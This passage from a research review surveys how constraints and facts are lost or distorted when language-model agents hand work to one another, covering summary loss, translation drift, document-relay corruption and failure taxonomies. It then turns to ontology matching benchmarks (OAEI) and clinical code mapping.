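| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The limits mostly survived when the summaries had more room, in contrast to the high loss rates elsewhere. Twenty-five words is very short, but the facts survived almost intact at that length, so the cuts were selective and fell mostly on the limits.

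A common explanation is that a summarizing model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the limits. Chen suggests a version of this, as do Salle and colleagues. Wang, Goyal and colleagues tested a related idea, that models discard limits because they treat them as background. When they relabeled the same limits as instructions, survival scores changed by at most about 0.07 in either direction. Explicitly telling models to prioritize the limits helped one model but did not reliably help another. Nobody has established why the loss is so selective.

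The same study measured how strongly a limit has to be worded to affect the next agent. The private detail stayed in the handoff, and only the wording of the limit changed. For GPT-5-mini, the detail appeared in the final output this often:

| Wording of the limit | Leaks in 48 outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 |
| A polite request to consider not disclosing it | 6 |
| A statement that it is confidential | 2 |
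| A direct order not to disclose it | 2 |

These counts come from matching specific phrases. A second method that also caught paraphrases found more leaks but the same sharp drop between the vague hint and the polite request. Because four of the five rows contain some kind of limit, the results show loss of force under fairly clean conditions.

The polite request was soft but specific, and it prevented most leaks. Unlike the executor in the blocker experiment, the receiving agent here had not been told to treat caveats as non-blocking. "Recent kidney test recommended" might therefore work better than the blocker experiment suggests if the receiving agent takes recommendations seriously. The comparison is loose, because an agent can keep a detail out of a report and still finish its task, while acting on a blocker means refusing to finish.

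Without a handoff, a single GPT-5-mini agent with direct access to the material and all its limits still leaked in 20 of 48 outputs, compared with 2 of 48 after a handoff that stated the limit explicitly. A clear handoff record can apparently be safer than a long history in which the limit is easy to overlook.

### Weaker and stronger models

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, tested agents that check a bank's customers, for example by looking for possible matches with a sanctions list. They counted how often a relevant fact one agent had found was missing from the records passed on. In the hardest cases, the fact had to cross two handoffs. With Qwen2.5-32B, a pipeline of agents lost 9 of 16 such facts, and an orchestrator with sub-agents lost 22 of 26. With gpt-4.1-mini, they lost 1 of 30 and 1 of 18, respectively. The single-agent version lost none, but it had no handoffs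 where a loss could be counted.

Losing facts did not always make the agents too permissive. Sometimes the missing fact would have cleared the customer, such as a date of birth that didn't match the suspect's, and the final agent escalated a case it should have closed. In the pharmacy example, the summary would omit the pharmacist's confirmation, and the woman would go without her medicine. The counts are small, and the agents handled only 8 of 596 cases correctly from start to finish, so the study is better evidence of a large difference between two models than of a general rate.

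In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that the model mattered more than an extra summary. Their agents chose settings for tasks such as granting IT access, subject to requirements that a program could check. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, and free-text handoffs, 62.5% of decisions broke a requirement. Adding a step that shortened the handoff to 120 words raised this to 75%. With structured handoffs, the rate was 56.2% with or without that step. The larger gpt-oss-20b, with structured handoffs and no shortening step, broke a requirement in only 2.8% of decisions, and gemma-4-12b did so in 8.3% under the same conditions.

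These comparisons suggest that some of the losses will shrink as models improve, and none of the experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026. But newer or larger models did not always do better. GPT-5.4's summaries lost an average of 1.8 of the three anti-cheating rules, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries led other models to break company rules about half the time.

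## Longer chains and records of failed runs

In most of the single-handoff experiments, a constraint had to survive one rewrite, but the metformin order went through several. Researchers have studied these longer chains in two ways. Some pass content through a fixed series of steps and compare the final version with the original. Others collect records of failed runs and label what went wrong in each.

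### From product report to advertisement

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a chain of three agents that turns a technical report into an advertisement. An "R&D engineer" reads the report and writes an interpretation, an "advertising designer" drafts copy from the interpretation, and a "product manager" polishes the draft. Only the engineer sees the report, and none of the agents is told to keep the meaning from drifting.

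GPT-5 compared each finished advertisement with the report and scored the drift from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means the facts match. Scores of 4 to 6 are for missing constraints, such as calling a product "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools. A promise of 15 hours of battery life based only on a laboratory test would score 7 or 8, and invented claims score 9 or 10.

The researchers used five product reports and ran each three times. Average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Of the 61 changes they classified, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, three were misrepresentations and two were fabrications.

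Advertisements are supposed to embellish, and a human copywriter with the full report would probably leave out the laboratory conditions too. The pool example is still worrying, because an honest advertiser would have to keep that limit. The experiment can't show whether the chain or the advertising task caused the omissions, because it has no version in which the last agent sees the report or one agent does the whole job. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that the drift comes from agents working without the source. They scored only the final text, so the results don't show which agent dropped a condition. The scores are good evidence that a chain with a goal other than accuracy can strip out conditions, but weak evidence of how often hospital agents would do so.

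Another experiment in the same study used a medical task and a chain of five agents. The second agent recommended the correct treatment from clinical guidelines. The third, which the researchers had instructed to reason badly, recommended a different one. An auditor and a summarizer then completed the plan. The final plan was correct in all ten runs where the prompts didn't comment on the third agent's standing. It was wrong in all ten runs where the prompts described that agent as highly experienced, even though they also mentioned that authorities can be mistaken. The correct recommendation lost force without being compressed. The result also complicates the case for recording who set a constraint, because attribution that helps preserve a specialist's dose limit could equally help a bad recommendation displace it.

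### A hundred translations

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line and laugh at what comes out. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, played it with language models, which translated English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. One of them began as a report that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. With Llama-3.1-8B translating through Thai, it changed as follows:

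| Round | What the text reported |
|---|---|
| 2 | A driver was fined after a slab damaged a car worth "up to £50,000" |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine after a rock came off it |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it |
| 100 | A small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it |

The figure of 50,000 remained unchanged through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

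Claude 3.5 Sonnet measured factual accuracy by splitting each version into individual claims and checking them against the original. With Llama and the news articles, accuracy fell roughly four times as fast through Thai as through French. In chains that mixed several languages and models, 5% to 8% of claims were still accurate after ten rounds, and about 4% after 100. The curve levelled off because so few accurate claims remained. This measure misses omissions because it checks only the claims still in the text, but the study's word-overlap measures do register missing text.

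Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each word, was one of two changes that reduced the damage in smaller tests with 30 news articles. With French and a temperature near zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, but at a temperature of 1.0 it kept falling. A model with almost no randomness probably soon reaches a wording that it translates to French and back unchanged. Any error from the first two rounds stays in the text. A chain of agents that do different jobs has no such stable wording, so a low temperature may help it less.

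The other change was a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. It preserved more of the original than a prompt that only asked for a translation.

The effect also occurs without translation. When models repeatedly rephrased English texts with instructions to keep the full meaning, accuracy was still declining at round 100. But the main models had seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and no real system translates a message 100 times. On the other hand, an agent writing a handoff usually has to shorten the message rather than preserve all of it.

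### Documents edited in relays

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on tasks closer to office work, using real documents from 52 fields. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into files by expense type. The next instruction is to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. Each instruction starts a new session that contains only the current documents and some irrelevant files, so the document serves as the handoff record.

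A relay is ten such round trips, or 20 edits. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that compares content rather than wording. In a recipe, the program treats 0.2 kg of butter as the same as 200 g, but 800 g as a serious error.

The three best models lost 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. The last column of this table shows how much content would have remained if each round trip had preserved the same share as the first, as in the compounding calculation from the theory section.

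| Model | Content left after 2 edits | After 20 edits | Compounding estimate for 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |

The estimate is too pessimistic for all five models, but by very different amounts. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would not have shown which was safer in a long chain.

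In a longer relay, GPT-5.4 retained 66.2% after 50 edits and 58.7% after 100, so the loss slowed but didn't stop. The design may explain part of the slowing. Most documents had fewer than ten different tasks, which the researchers repeated in rotation, and a model that has handled an edit well once will probably do so again. The loss might not slow in the same way in a pipeline where each agent does something new.

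Longer documents degraded more. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 retained 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant files improved the results of four GPT models by 3 to 8 points. Giving the same models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their results by an average of 6 points, though Laban and colleagues caution that their tool setup was basic. Python code was the exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

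The cautions from the theory section also apply to these scores. A high percentage can hide the loss of one vital rule, and two errors on a round trip can cancel each other out.

### Changing models in mid-conversation

Many systems switch models during a conversation, for instance when one provider is unavailable. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, ICLR 2026) examines conversations in which one model handles the early turns and another answers the last. It compares the results with those from conversations the second model handles alone.

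On a test of following instructions over several turns, the switch changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. On a test of answering questions in conversation, it changed the score by up to 4 points in either direction. The researchers compare these effects to the gap between GPT-5-nano and the larger GPT-5-mini.

The second model received the earlier conversation, so a detail lost in summarizing cannot explain the change. Its behavior depended on which model had written the text it was reading. Some models did worse with almost any other model's history, and others did better. Two quantities explained about 70% of the variation: how strongly a model's text affects its successor, and how sensitive a model is to text from others. Replacing the hospital's agent could therefore change how the pharmacy's agent behaves, even if it still receives every constraint.

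*The Handoff Tax* (2026) examines agents that take over another model's unfinished programming job. A weaker model taking over from a stronger one needed substantially more steps with no record of the earlier work than with a summary. When a stronger model took over, it needed a similar number of steps with the full history as with a summary, but each step cost more with the full history. These results measure effort, so a summary that saves money may still omit a rule.

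### Labelled records of failed runs

In all of these experiments, the researchers set the sequence of steps. Records of failed runs show less orderly work, including repeated steps, unanswered questions and agents that stop too early.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) used such records to build MAST, a taxonomy of 14 kinds of failure. They began with more than 150 runs of five systems, including ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. The records averaged over 15,000 lines. Annotators read them without a fixed list of categories, noted what went wrong and grouped similar problems.

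Three annotators then labelled the same five runs independently. Their agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They rewrote the definitions and labelled new runs, and kappa eventually reached 0.88. Labels from OpenAI's o1 model, given the same definitions, agreed with the experts' labels at a kappa of 0.77. Agreement was 0.79 on two systems not used to develop the taxonomy. Automatic labelling made a much larger collection practical, and the latest version covers 1,642 runs.

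Four of the labels are close to meaning loss:

| Label | Share in April 2025 (over 200 runs) | Share in latest version (1,642 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| Ignored another agent's input | 0.17% | 1.90% |
| Lost conversation history | 3.33% | 2.80% |
| Disobeyed the task specification | 10.98% | 11.8% |

These are shares of all the failures the annotators or the model identified, so they don't measure how many runs had each problem. In the latest version, the first three labels add up to less than 6%. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that agents seldom fail because information goes missing between them, and more often fail because they don't follow the specification.

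A successor from October 2026, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, covers debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Pitre, Hou and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks and built a taxonomy from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A language model proposed and assigned most of the labels. Three people annotated each of 200 failed debates, and their sets of labels overlapped by an average of 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones, where 1 means identical sets.

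Of the failed debates, 94.9% included a failure to recover from an error or accept a correction, and 83.4% included a problem with reaching a decision, such as agreeing too early. A debate could receive several labels. This resembles loss of force, since the right answer was often available to the agents. In 13.5% of debates, a minority of agents started with the correct answer and failed to persuade the group, while a correct minority prevailed in 5.8%.

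### Labels and causes

An annotator who had the full record of the metformin case could defend three different labels. The hospital agent omitted the allergy, which under MAST would be withheld information. The pharmacy agent didn't ask about allergies, which could count as a failure to ask for clarification. It also accepted the tool's success message without checking the tablet, which could count as incomplete verification. Annotators may also undercount omissions, because to notice that a fact is missing they have to remember it from thousands of lines earlier.

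High agreement between annotators shows that they apply the definitions consistently, but not that the labelled event caused the failure or that another set of definitions would give similar shares. The share for ignored input rose elevenfold between the two versions of MAST, as the collection of runs changed. Labels can also vary when models assign them. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, several judge models given the same final answers and correct solutions disagreed about the detailed reasons for failure.

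An event that is just as common in successful runs as in failed ones is a poor explanation for failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to agents investigating technical faults. With Gemini 3 Flash, needless repetition of steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Pitre and colleagues had a model label 500 successful debates without telling it how they had ended, and found at least one error in 91.2%. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, but persistence with a wrong framing of the question was far more common in failed debates (60%) than in successful ones (8%).

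Even that contrast is open to interpretation. Pitre and colleagues conclude that the main problem is failure to correct mistakes rather than the initial mistakes themselves. But in their analysis of majorities, 40.6% of debates began with a wrong majority and stayed wrong, while only 3.6% began with a correct majority and became wrong, so about 92% of the wrong outcomes started with a wrong majority. Calling such a debate a bad start or a failed recovery is largely a choice of label, and Pitre and colleagues advise against treating the labels as causal explanations.

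To test what causes a failure, researchers have to change one thing and run the task again. When Pitre and colleagues gave agents a way to look up evidence, the failure rate on two sets of questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. These comparisons show more about causes than the share of failures given any one label, though they concern debates between agents rather than handoffs.

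### One bad step or many small ones

Laban and colleagues counted a round trip in the document relays as a critical failure if the document's score dropped by at least 10 points. These failures accounted for about 80% or more of all the damage, depending on the model, and many round trips between them were nearly perfect. The average results still decline smoothly because the drops came at different points in different relays.

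With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of relays had a critical failure in the first round trip, and 38% had at least one by the tenth. A developer who watches a few short runs could easily see no serious damage. Some documents came through nearly intact and others lost a large part, so an average of 81% doesn't describe either group.

The other studies are less informative on this point. The translation curves average over many texts, so they could hide sudden changes like the one that turned a lorry driver into a bus. The advertising study scored only the final text, and MAST's shares don't measure how much damage each failure did. The debates do have something like a turning point, since reasoning errors are most common in the first round and errors in reaching a consensus increase in the second, when agents first see each other's answers. But debaters can reread the question in every round, whereas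 a pharmacy agent that has only the latest message can't go back to the original, so a bad step is less likely to be corrected.

Stronger models lost less content in the relays. GPT-4o retained 14.7% of the content after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, retained 71.5%. The strongest models still had critical failures, but later and in fewer relays. The newest model in the test dates from March 2026, so current models may well do better.

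Cemri and colleagues argue that better models won't be enough to prevent failures, because many come from how developers organize the agents. Their early runs used GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, and the share of failures under each label doesn't show whether they are right. Pitre and colleagues found that early consensus, wrong framing and ignored corrections did not vary significantly by model, but they compared only a few open-weight models.

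Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept the entries but altered them. In a medication list, for example, counting the entries could reveal a deleted dose limit, but only a comparison with the original would show that a limit had changed from 1,000 mg to 2,000 mg.

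## Ontology matching evaluations

In the metformin case, the pharmacy already had a table for converting the hospital's drug codes. Two agents that deal with each other for the first time may have no such table and would have to work out the correspondences themselves. Researchers have spent more than two decades building and testing software for this task, called ontology matching. Since 2004, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has compared tools on the same pairs of ontologies. The figures below come from its 2025 campaign, the latest with a full report. The next results were scheduled for the end of September and the final papers for November (OAEI, 2026).

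### How tools find matches

A match consists of one entry from each ontology, the relation between them (equivalent, broader or narrower) and a confidence value, usually between 0 and 1. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) lists the clues that tools use to find matches: names, hierarchy, instances (the data filed under an entry) and logical rules.

Names are the simplest clue that two terms match. A matching tool ignores differences such as capital letters, then looks for identical or similar names and synonyms. The hierarchy helps when a name has several meanings, since "cold" in a list of infections probably doesn't match "cold" in a list of sensations. Instances help too. If librarians often give two headings to the same books, those books can show that the headings mean the same thing. Logical rules let a tool discard matches that contradict each other.

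Some newer matching tools add a language model. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor) describes a tool built from language-model agents. The tool compares entries by name, description and position in the hierarchy, ranks the candidate matches on each comparison and combines the rankings. A model then checks the best candidates.

A matching tool may use less information than its design suggests. Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, in *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*, report a test of LogMap, one of the longest-running tools, on records that link drugs, genes and effects. The records had no names, and LogMap couldn't match them. It found matches after the organizers added names, and changing the linked drugs and genes made no difference.

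### Precision, recall and F-measure

OAEI scores a tool against a reference alignment, a list of matches that the organizers treat as correct:

- Precision is the share of the tool's matches that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the correct matches that the tool found.
- F-measure combines the two: F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the reference contains ten matches between the hospital's products and the pharmacy's, and a tool proposes eight matches, of which six are correct. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.6, and its F-measure is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35 = 0.67.

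The F-measure weights precision and recall equally, but the errors they measure affect an agent differently. When a match is missing, the agent has no code for the product and may have to stop or ask, whereas a wrong match gives it a valid code for the wrong tablets.

### Anatomy and coherence

OAEI's anatomy task is to match 2,744 terms for mouse anatomy with 3,304 for human anatomy. Matcha, the most accurate of the 11 entries in 2025, had an F-measure of 0.941. It proposed 1,485 matches, about 73 of them wrong, and missed about 105 correct ones.

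Many of these matches are easy. A program that only looks for identical names found 62% of the correct matches with hardly any errors, for an F-measure of 0.766. Where the names differ, Matcha found 82% of the correct matches and LogMap found 60%.

An alignment is coherent if merging the two ontologies creates no impossible concepts, meaning concepts that can't have any members. Suppose that in the hospital's ontology, no tablet is both ordinary and modified-release. If a tool matches both kinds as equivalent to the pharmacy's "metformin 500 mg tablet", they also become equivalent to each other. This contradicts the hospital's ontology and makes all three concepts impossible. Software that reasons over the merged ontology could then conclude both that every modified-release tablet contains tartrazine and that none does, because any statement is true of all members of an empty group. Labeling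 the pharmacy's entry as broader than the other two would avoid the contradiction.

OAEI (2025) checked the anatomy alignments for coherence with a reasoner, a program that works out what logical statements imply:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | No |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | No |
| ALIN | 0.942 | 0.884 | 0.912 | No |
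| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | Yes |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | Yes |

Only four of the 11 entries were coherent, and all four were versions of LogMap, which uses logical reasoning to keep its matches consistent. A fifth, lightweight version with only some of LogMap's components was not coherent. In the OAEI (2024) campaign, two of seven entries were coherent, and both were also versions of LogMap, so the increase doesn't show that other developers have solved the problem.

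Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, and about 8% of LogMap's matches were wrong. But an agent can check coherence without knowing the correct matches, which it would need to measure precision, so the check would work on two ontologies that nobody has matched before. The check does require the ontologies to state which concepts cannot overlap, and the schema for a tool call usually describes only fields and types.

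### Conservativity

A coherent alignment can still change the meaning of one of the ontologies. An alignment is conservative if merging the ontologies adds no new relations between concepts within either one.

OAEI (2025) tests this on seven ontologies about organizing academic conferences, which form 21 pairs. In one of the most frequent violations, the alignments of five tools turned every invited speaker in an ontology called EKAW into the author of a paper. OAEI lists this relation but not the matches that caused it. It could have happened like this:

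1. The other ontology, EDAS, classifies presenters as a kind of author, because people usually present their own papers.
2. A tool matches the presenters in EKAW with those in EDAS, and EKAW's paper authors with EDAS's authors. Both matches look right.
3. In the merged ontology, every EKAW presenter is now a paper author. If EKAW classifies invited speakers as presenters, they become paper authors too, including those who have not written a paper.

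A person who reviewed these matches one at a time could approve both, because the false relation appears only when they are combined.

All seven tools on the conference track added relations of this kind:

| Tool | F-measure | Incoherent alignments (out of 21) | New relations added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 7 | 111 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0 | 21 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 9 | 90 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 8 | 101 |
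| MDMapper | 0.58 | 3 | 81 |
| LogMapLt | 0.56 | 3 | 97 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0 | 2 |

ALIN and LogMap have almost the same F-measure, but ALIN added five times as many relations. LSMatch added only two, perhaps because it proposes few matches and finds only 41% of the correct ones. OAEI also reports a version of the F-measure that gives precision more weight, which probably suits agents better. ALIN falls from first to fifth on that version, and LSMatch rises from last to third.

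The organizers caution that some of the new relations may be correct inferences that neither ontology could have produced alone. Some merges made a PowerPoint presentation a kind of document, which most people would accept, but others made a record of attendance a kind of city. OAEI doesn't report how many correct and false relations each tool added, so ALIN's count of 111 is only an upper limit on the number of false relations it added.

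### Confidence values

Five of the seven tools on the conference track had a confidence of 1.0 for every match, so an agent could not use the values to decide which matches to check. According to Qiang and colleagues, OAEI's evaluation software fills in the 1.0 for Agent-OM, whose files contain no confidence values because its combined rankings have no statistical link to confidence. A reader of the processed file could mistake the 1.0 for the tool's own estimate.

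Graded values can also mislead. In a task on the circular economy, Matcha's values ranged from 0.6 to 1, and every match with the highest value was wrong. Discarding matches below 0.93 removed 178 wrong ones and no correct ones, but 44 wrong ones remained. LogMap's lowest value on the same task was 0.5, and most of its matches with that value were correct. A cutoff of 0.9 would have improved Matcha's output but removed correct matches from LogMap's. The organizers could find the best cutoff because they had the reference answers, which an agent matching two new schemas would not have.

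Even the reference answers are less certain than their confidence value of 1.0 suggests. When OAEI asked a group of people to rate the conference matches, some matches received almost no agreement.

### Broader, narrower and overlapping concepts

Most tasks in the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) require tools to find only equivalent concepts, so they don't test whether a tool can recognize that a pharmacy's tablet code is broader than a hospital's. In 2025, OAEI introduced a track called Beyond Equivalence, in which tools also have to identify broader, narrower, overlapping and separate concepts.

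Half of the track uses industrial product catalogs. On four of the five catalog pairs, no tool reached an F-measure of 1%. On the fifth pair, where most of the reference matches were equivalences, the best tool scored 44%. On another measure, which gave credit for partly correct relations, no tool averaged more than 13% across the five pairs.

These scores are low partly because the catalogs seldom have equivalent entries. For one pair of catalogs, the reference contains 255 equivalences and 17,738 overlaps. Tools designed for this track might do much better, but those available in 2025 would be a poor choice for matching two stock lists.

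Language models have had similar trouble. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* cites a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues that applied a prompting method from OAEI's benchmarks to a larger, unpublished alignment. The method lost most of its accuracy and failed on broader and narrower matches.

Sometimes one entry in an ontology corresponds to a combination of several in another. For example, "accepted paper" in one conference ontology may correspond to "paper" plus "has a decision" plus "acceptance" in another. The hospital's product might correspond to a pharmacy tablet code plus a release type plus an ingredient list. In one OAEI task that required such combinations, Matcha was the only entrant and got none right.

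### Language models as checkers

LogMap identifies uncertain matches and normally settles them by its own rules. Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, sent these matches to a language model instead. The version that worked best gave the model both names, any synonyms and a broader category for each entry, and asked for a true or false answer on whether the two entries mean the same thing. One question was whether "alveolus epithelium", under "lung epithelium", is the same as "Alveolar_Epithelium", under "Epithelium".

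The researchers used nine biomedical tasks, with about 1,000 uncertain matches in each on average. They compared five commercial models and six ways of asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best:

| | Correct matches accepted | Wrong matches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LogMap alone | 85% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 73% |

The model was much better at rejecting wrong matches, but it still accepted more than a quarter of them. Over whole alignments, the average F-measure rose only from 0.737 to 0.749. Precision improved from 0.811 to 0.851, while recall fell slightly. The model checked only matches that LogMap had found, so it could remove errors but couldn't add missing matches. In OAEI's official biomedical track, which scores matches somewhat differently, the F-measure rose from 0.718 to 0.751, and LogMap moved from fifth to second out of ten.

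Performance varied with the task and the form of the question. On one pair of medical vocabularies, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected more than half of the correct matches, and the F-measure fell from 0.710 to 0.694. On the anatomy task, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.08 with a structured prompt and 0.59 with an ordinary question that included synonyms. On this scale, 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong matches and 1 means perfect.

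Lushnei and colleagues also compared the models with simulated experts, which are programs that have the reference answers but reply wrongly at a set rate. LogMap did about as well with Gemini 2.5 Flash as with a simulated expert that was wrong 20% of the time, and significantly worse than with one that was wrong 10% of the time. No human experts took part, and the simulated errors are random, whereas a model's errors probably follow a pattern. In a test with another Gemini model, the overall score hardly changed over four runs, so asking the same model again may not correct many of its errors.

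Whether a checker that is wrong 20% of the time is good enough depends on how the matching tool uses it. OAEI's interactive track gave simulated experts to two tools, with these F-measures on the conference ontologies:

| Simulated expert | ALIN | LogMap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Never wrong | 0.790 | 0.723 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.708 | 0.700 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.635 | 0.683 |
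| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.574 | 0.680 |

ALIN gained more from a perfect expert but did worse with an expert who had a 20% error rate than with no expert. The results imply that only about 12 of every 100 matches ALIN asked about were correct. At that error rate, the expert would accept about 10 of those 12, but also about 18 of the 88 wrong ones, so nearly two-thirds of the accepted matches would be wrong. An agent that sends a checker every remotely possible match would have the same problem.

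The models in Lushnei and colleagues' study are old by late 2026, and current ones may make fewer errors. The scores could also be too high if the models had seen the reference answers in training. When the researchers gave a model only the identifiers of two entries, it did no better than chance, which suggests that it hadn't memorized the answer files. That test would not detect matches that a model had learned by name from other sources.

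### Chained mappings

If the hospital and the pharmacy have no direct mapping, an agent could go through a third vocabulary, such as a national drug list. The theory section explained how combining two mappings can lose links between rows. *Lost in Translation* (Tordai, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2010) measured a simpler property, how often following two correct-looking matches in sequence leads to the right concept.

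In one study, researchers joined existing mappings into two-step chains in three domains, and human experts judged samples of the chains. The medical set had 151 ontologies. The cultural heritage set had an art and architecture thesaurus (AAT) and two general dictionaries, the English WordNet and the Dutch Cornetto. The library set had subject headings from the American (LCSH), French (Rameau) and German (SWD) national libraries. The experts counted a chain as correct only if its two ends were exact or close matches.

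The next table compares the precision of the chains with the usual compounding estimate, the product of the two links' precisions.

| Domain and route | Precision of the two links | Estimate for the chain | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all routes | 0.94, 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Heritage, AAT–WordNet–Cornetto | 0.82, 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Heritage, AAT–Cornetto–WordNet | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
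| Heritage, Cornetto–AAT–WordNet | 0.88, 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Library, SWD–Rameau–LCSH | 0.72, 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Library, LCSH–SWD–Rameau | 0.54, 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Library, Rameau–LCSH–SWD | 0.95, 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

The chains did better than the estimate on six of the seven routes, sometimes by a wide margin. Tordai and colleagues left the reason to later work. One possible reason is that a chain forms only when both links meet at the same middle entry, and a wrong link may often end at an entry with no onward link. Chaining would then miss matches rather than produce wrong ones. On the LCSH–SWD–Rameau route, for example, sets of 2,334 and 685 links produced only 146 chains. The study didn't measure recall, so the high precision doesn't show that chaining preserves most of the matches in the separate mappings.

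Precision was lower for chains whose two ends had no wording in common, at 0.68 in medicine and 0.56 between AAT and the two dictionaries. Many of the errors were shifts to a broader or narrower concept. One chain led from "blurred vision" in a drug-research ontology to "vision abnormal" in a list of adverse reactions. That chain would extend a doctor's instruction to stop a medicine if the patient's vision blurs to any abnormality of vision.

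In *Mapping Composition for Matching Large Life Science Ontologies*, Gross, Hartung and colleagues (2011) matched large anatomy ontologies through intermediate "hub" ontologies. They found that this was fast and could give better results than matching the ontologies directly.

The two findings are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Tordai and colleagues mainly compare chains with their individual links, while Gross and colleagues compare them with direct matches between the two end ontologies. A chain can be slightly less reliable than its links and still find matches that a direct comparison of names would miss. In the medical set, for example, one ontology has "cranial skeleton" and another has "skull". These names share no words, but a third ontology lists both as synonyms of "cranium", so a chain through it connects them.

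Chains can also filter out bad matches. Direct matches based only on synonyms had a precision of 0.36 in the medical set, but 0.60 when a third ontology's preferred name confirmed them.

All of this depends on which ontology serves as the hub. The medical vocabulary MeSH often lists narrower terms as synonyms, such as "nerve tremor" under "tremors". As a result, many mappings chained through it lead to broader or narrower concepts instead of equivalent ones. Hartung, Gross and colleagues, in *Effective Mapping Composition for Biomedical Ontologies*, therefore treat the choice of intermediate ontologies as a separate problem. For the metformin order, a suitable hub would have separate entries for release type and dye.

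### Matching schemas during a task

An agent that matches schemas mid-task will probably do worse than the best OAEI scores. Many of OAEI's tasks have public reference answers that developers can use to tune their tools, while a new pharmacy's schema has none. Matching across languages is harder still. When OAEI gave tools two archaeology vocabularies in several languages, the average F-measure was 0.44 for matching English with English and 0.04 for French with Italian. However, an agent may need to match only a dozen fields rather than thousands of concepts, and it can sometimes ask the other side what a field means.

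Qiang and colleagues suggest that a person check the matches where precision is important. If two agents exchange orders regularly, someone could check the matches once and store them, which would be safer than having the agents rematch the schemas for each order.

None of these evaluations had an agent act on the matches, so they don't show how often a wrong match leads to a wrong action. They also test only whether concepts correspond. With a perfect alignment, the pharmacy's agent would have ordered the right kind of tablet, but the kidney-test rule would still have been a recommendation.

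## Studies of clinical code mapping

Few results in ontology matching evaluations ever reach a patient's record. Maps between clinical code systems do, and researchers have compared large sets of records before and after translation to see which patients and facts changed. Most of the comparisons involve five systems:

- **ICD**, from the World Health Organization, classifies diagnoses and other reasons for using health services. Hospitals use it for statistics and billing, often in a national edition such as the American ICD-10-CM.
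- **SNOMED CT** is a more detailed vocabulary for clinical records, in which a concept can belong to several broader concepts at once.
- **LOINC** identifies laboratory tests and other measurements.
- **MedDRA** contains the terms in which companies and doctors report side effects to drug regulators.
- **The OMOP common data model** is a standard database layout for research. OHDSI, the research community that maintains it, translates diagnoses from other systems into SNOMED CT.

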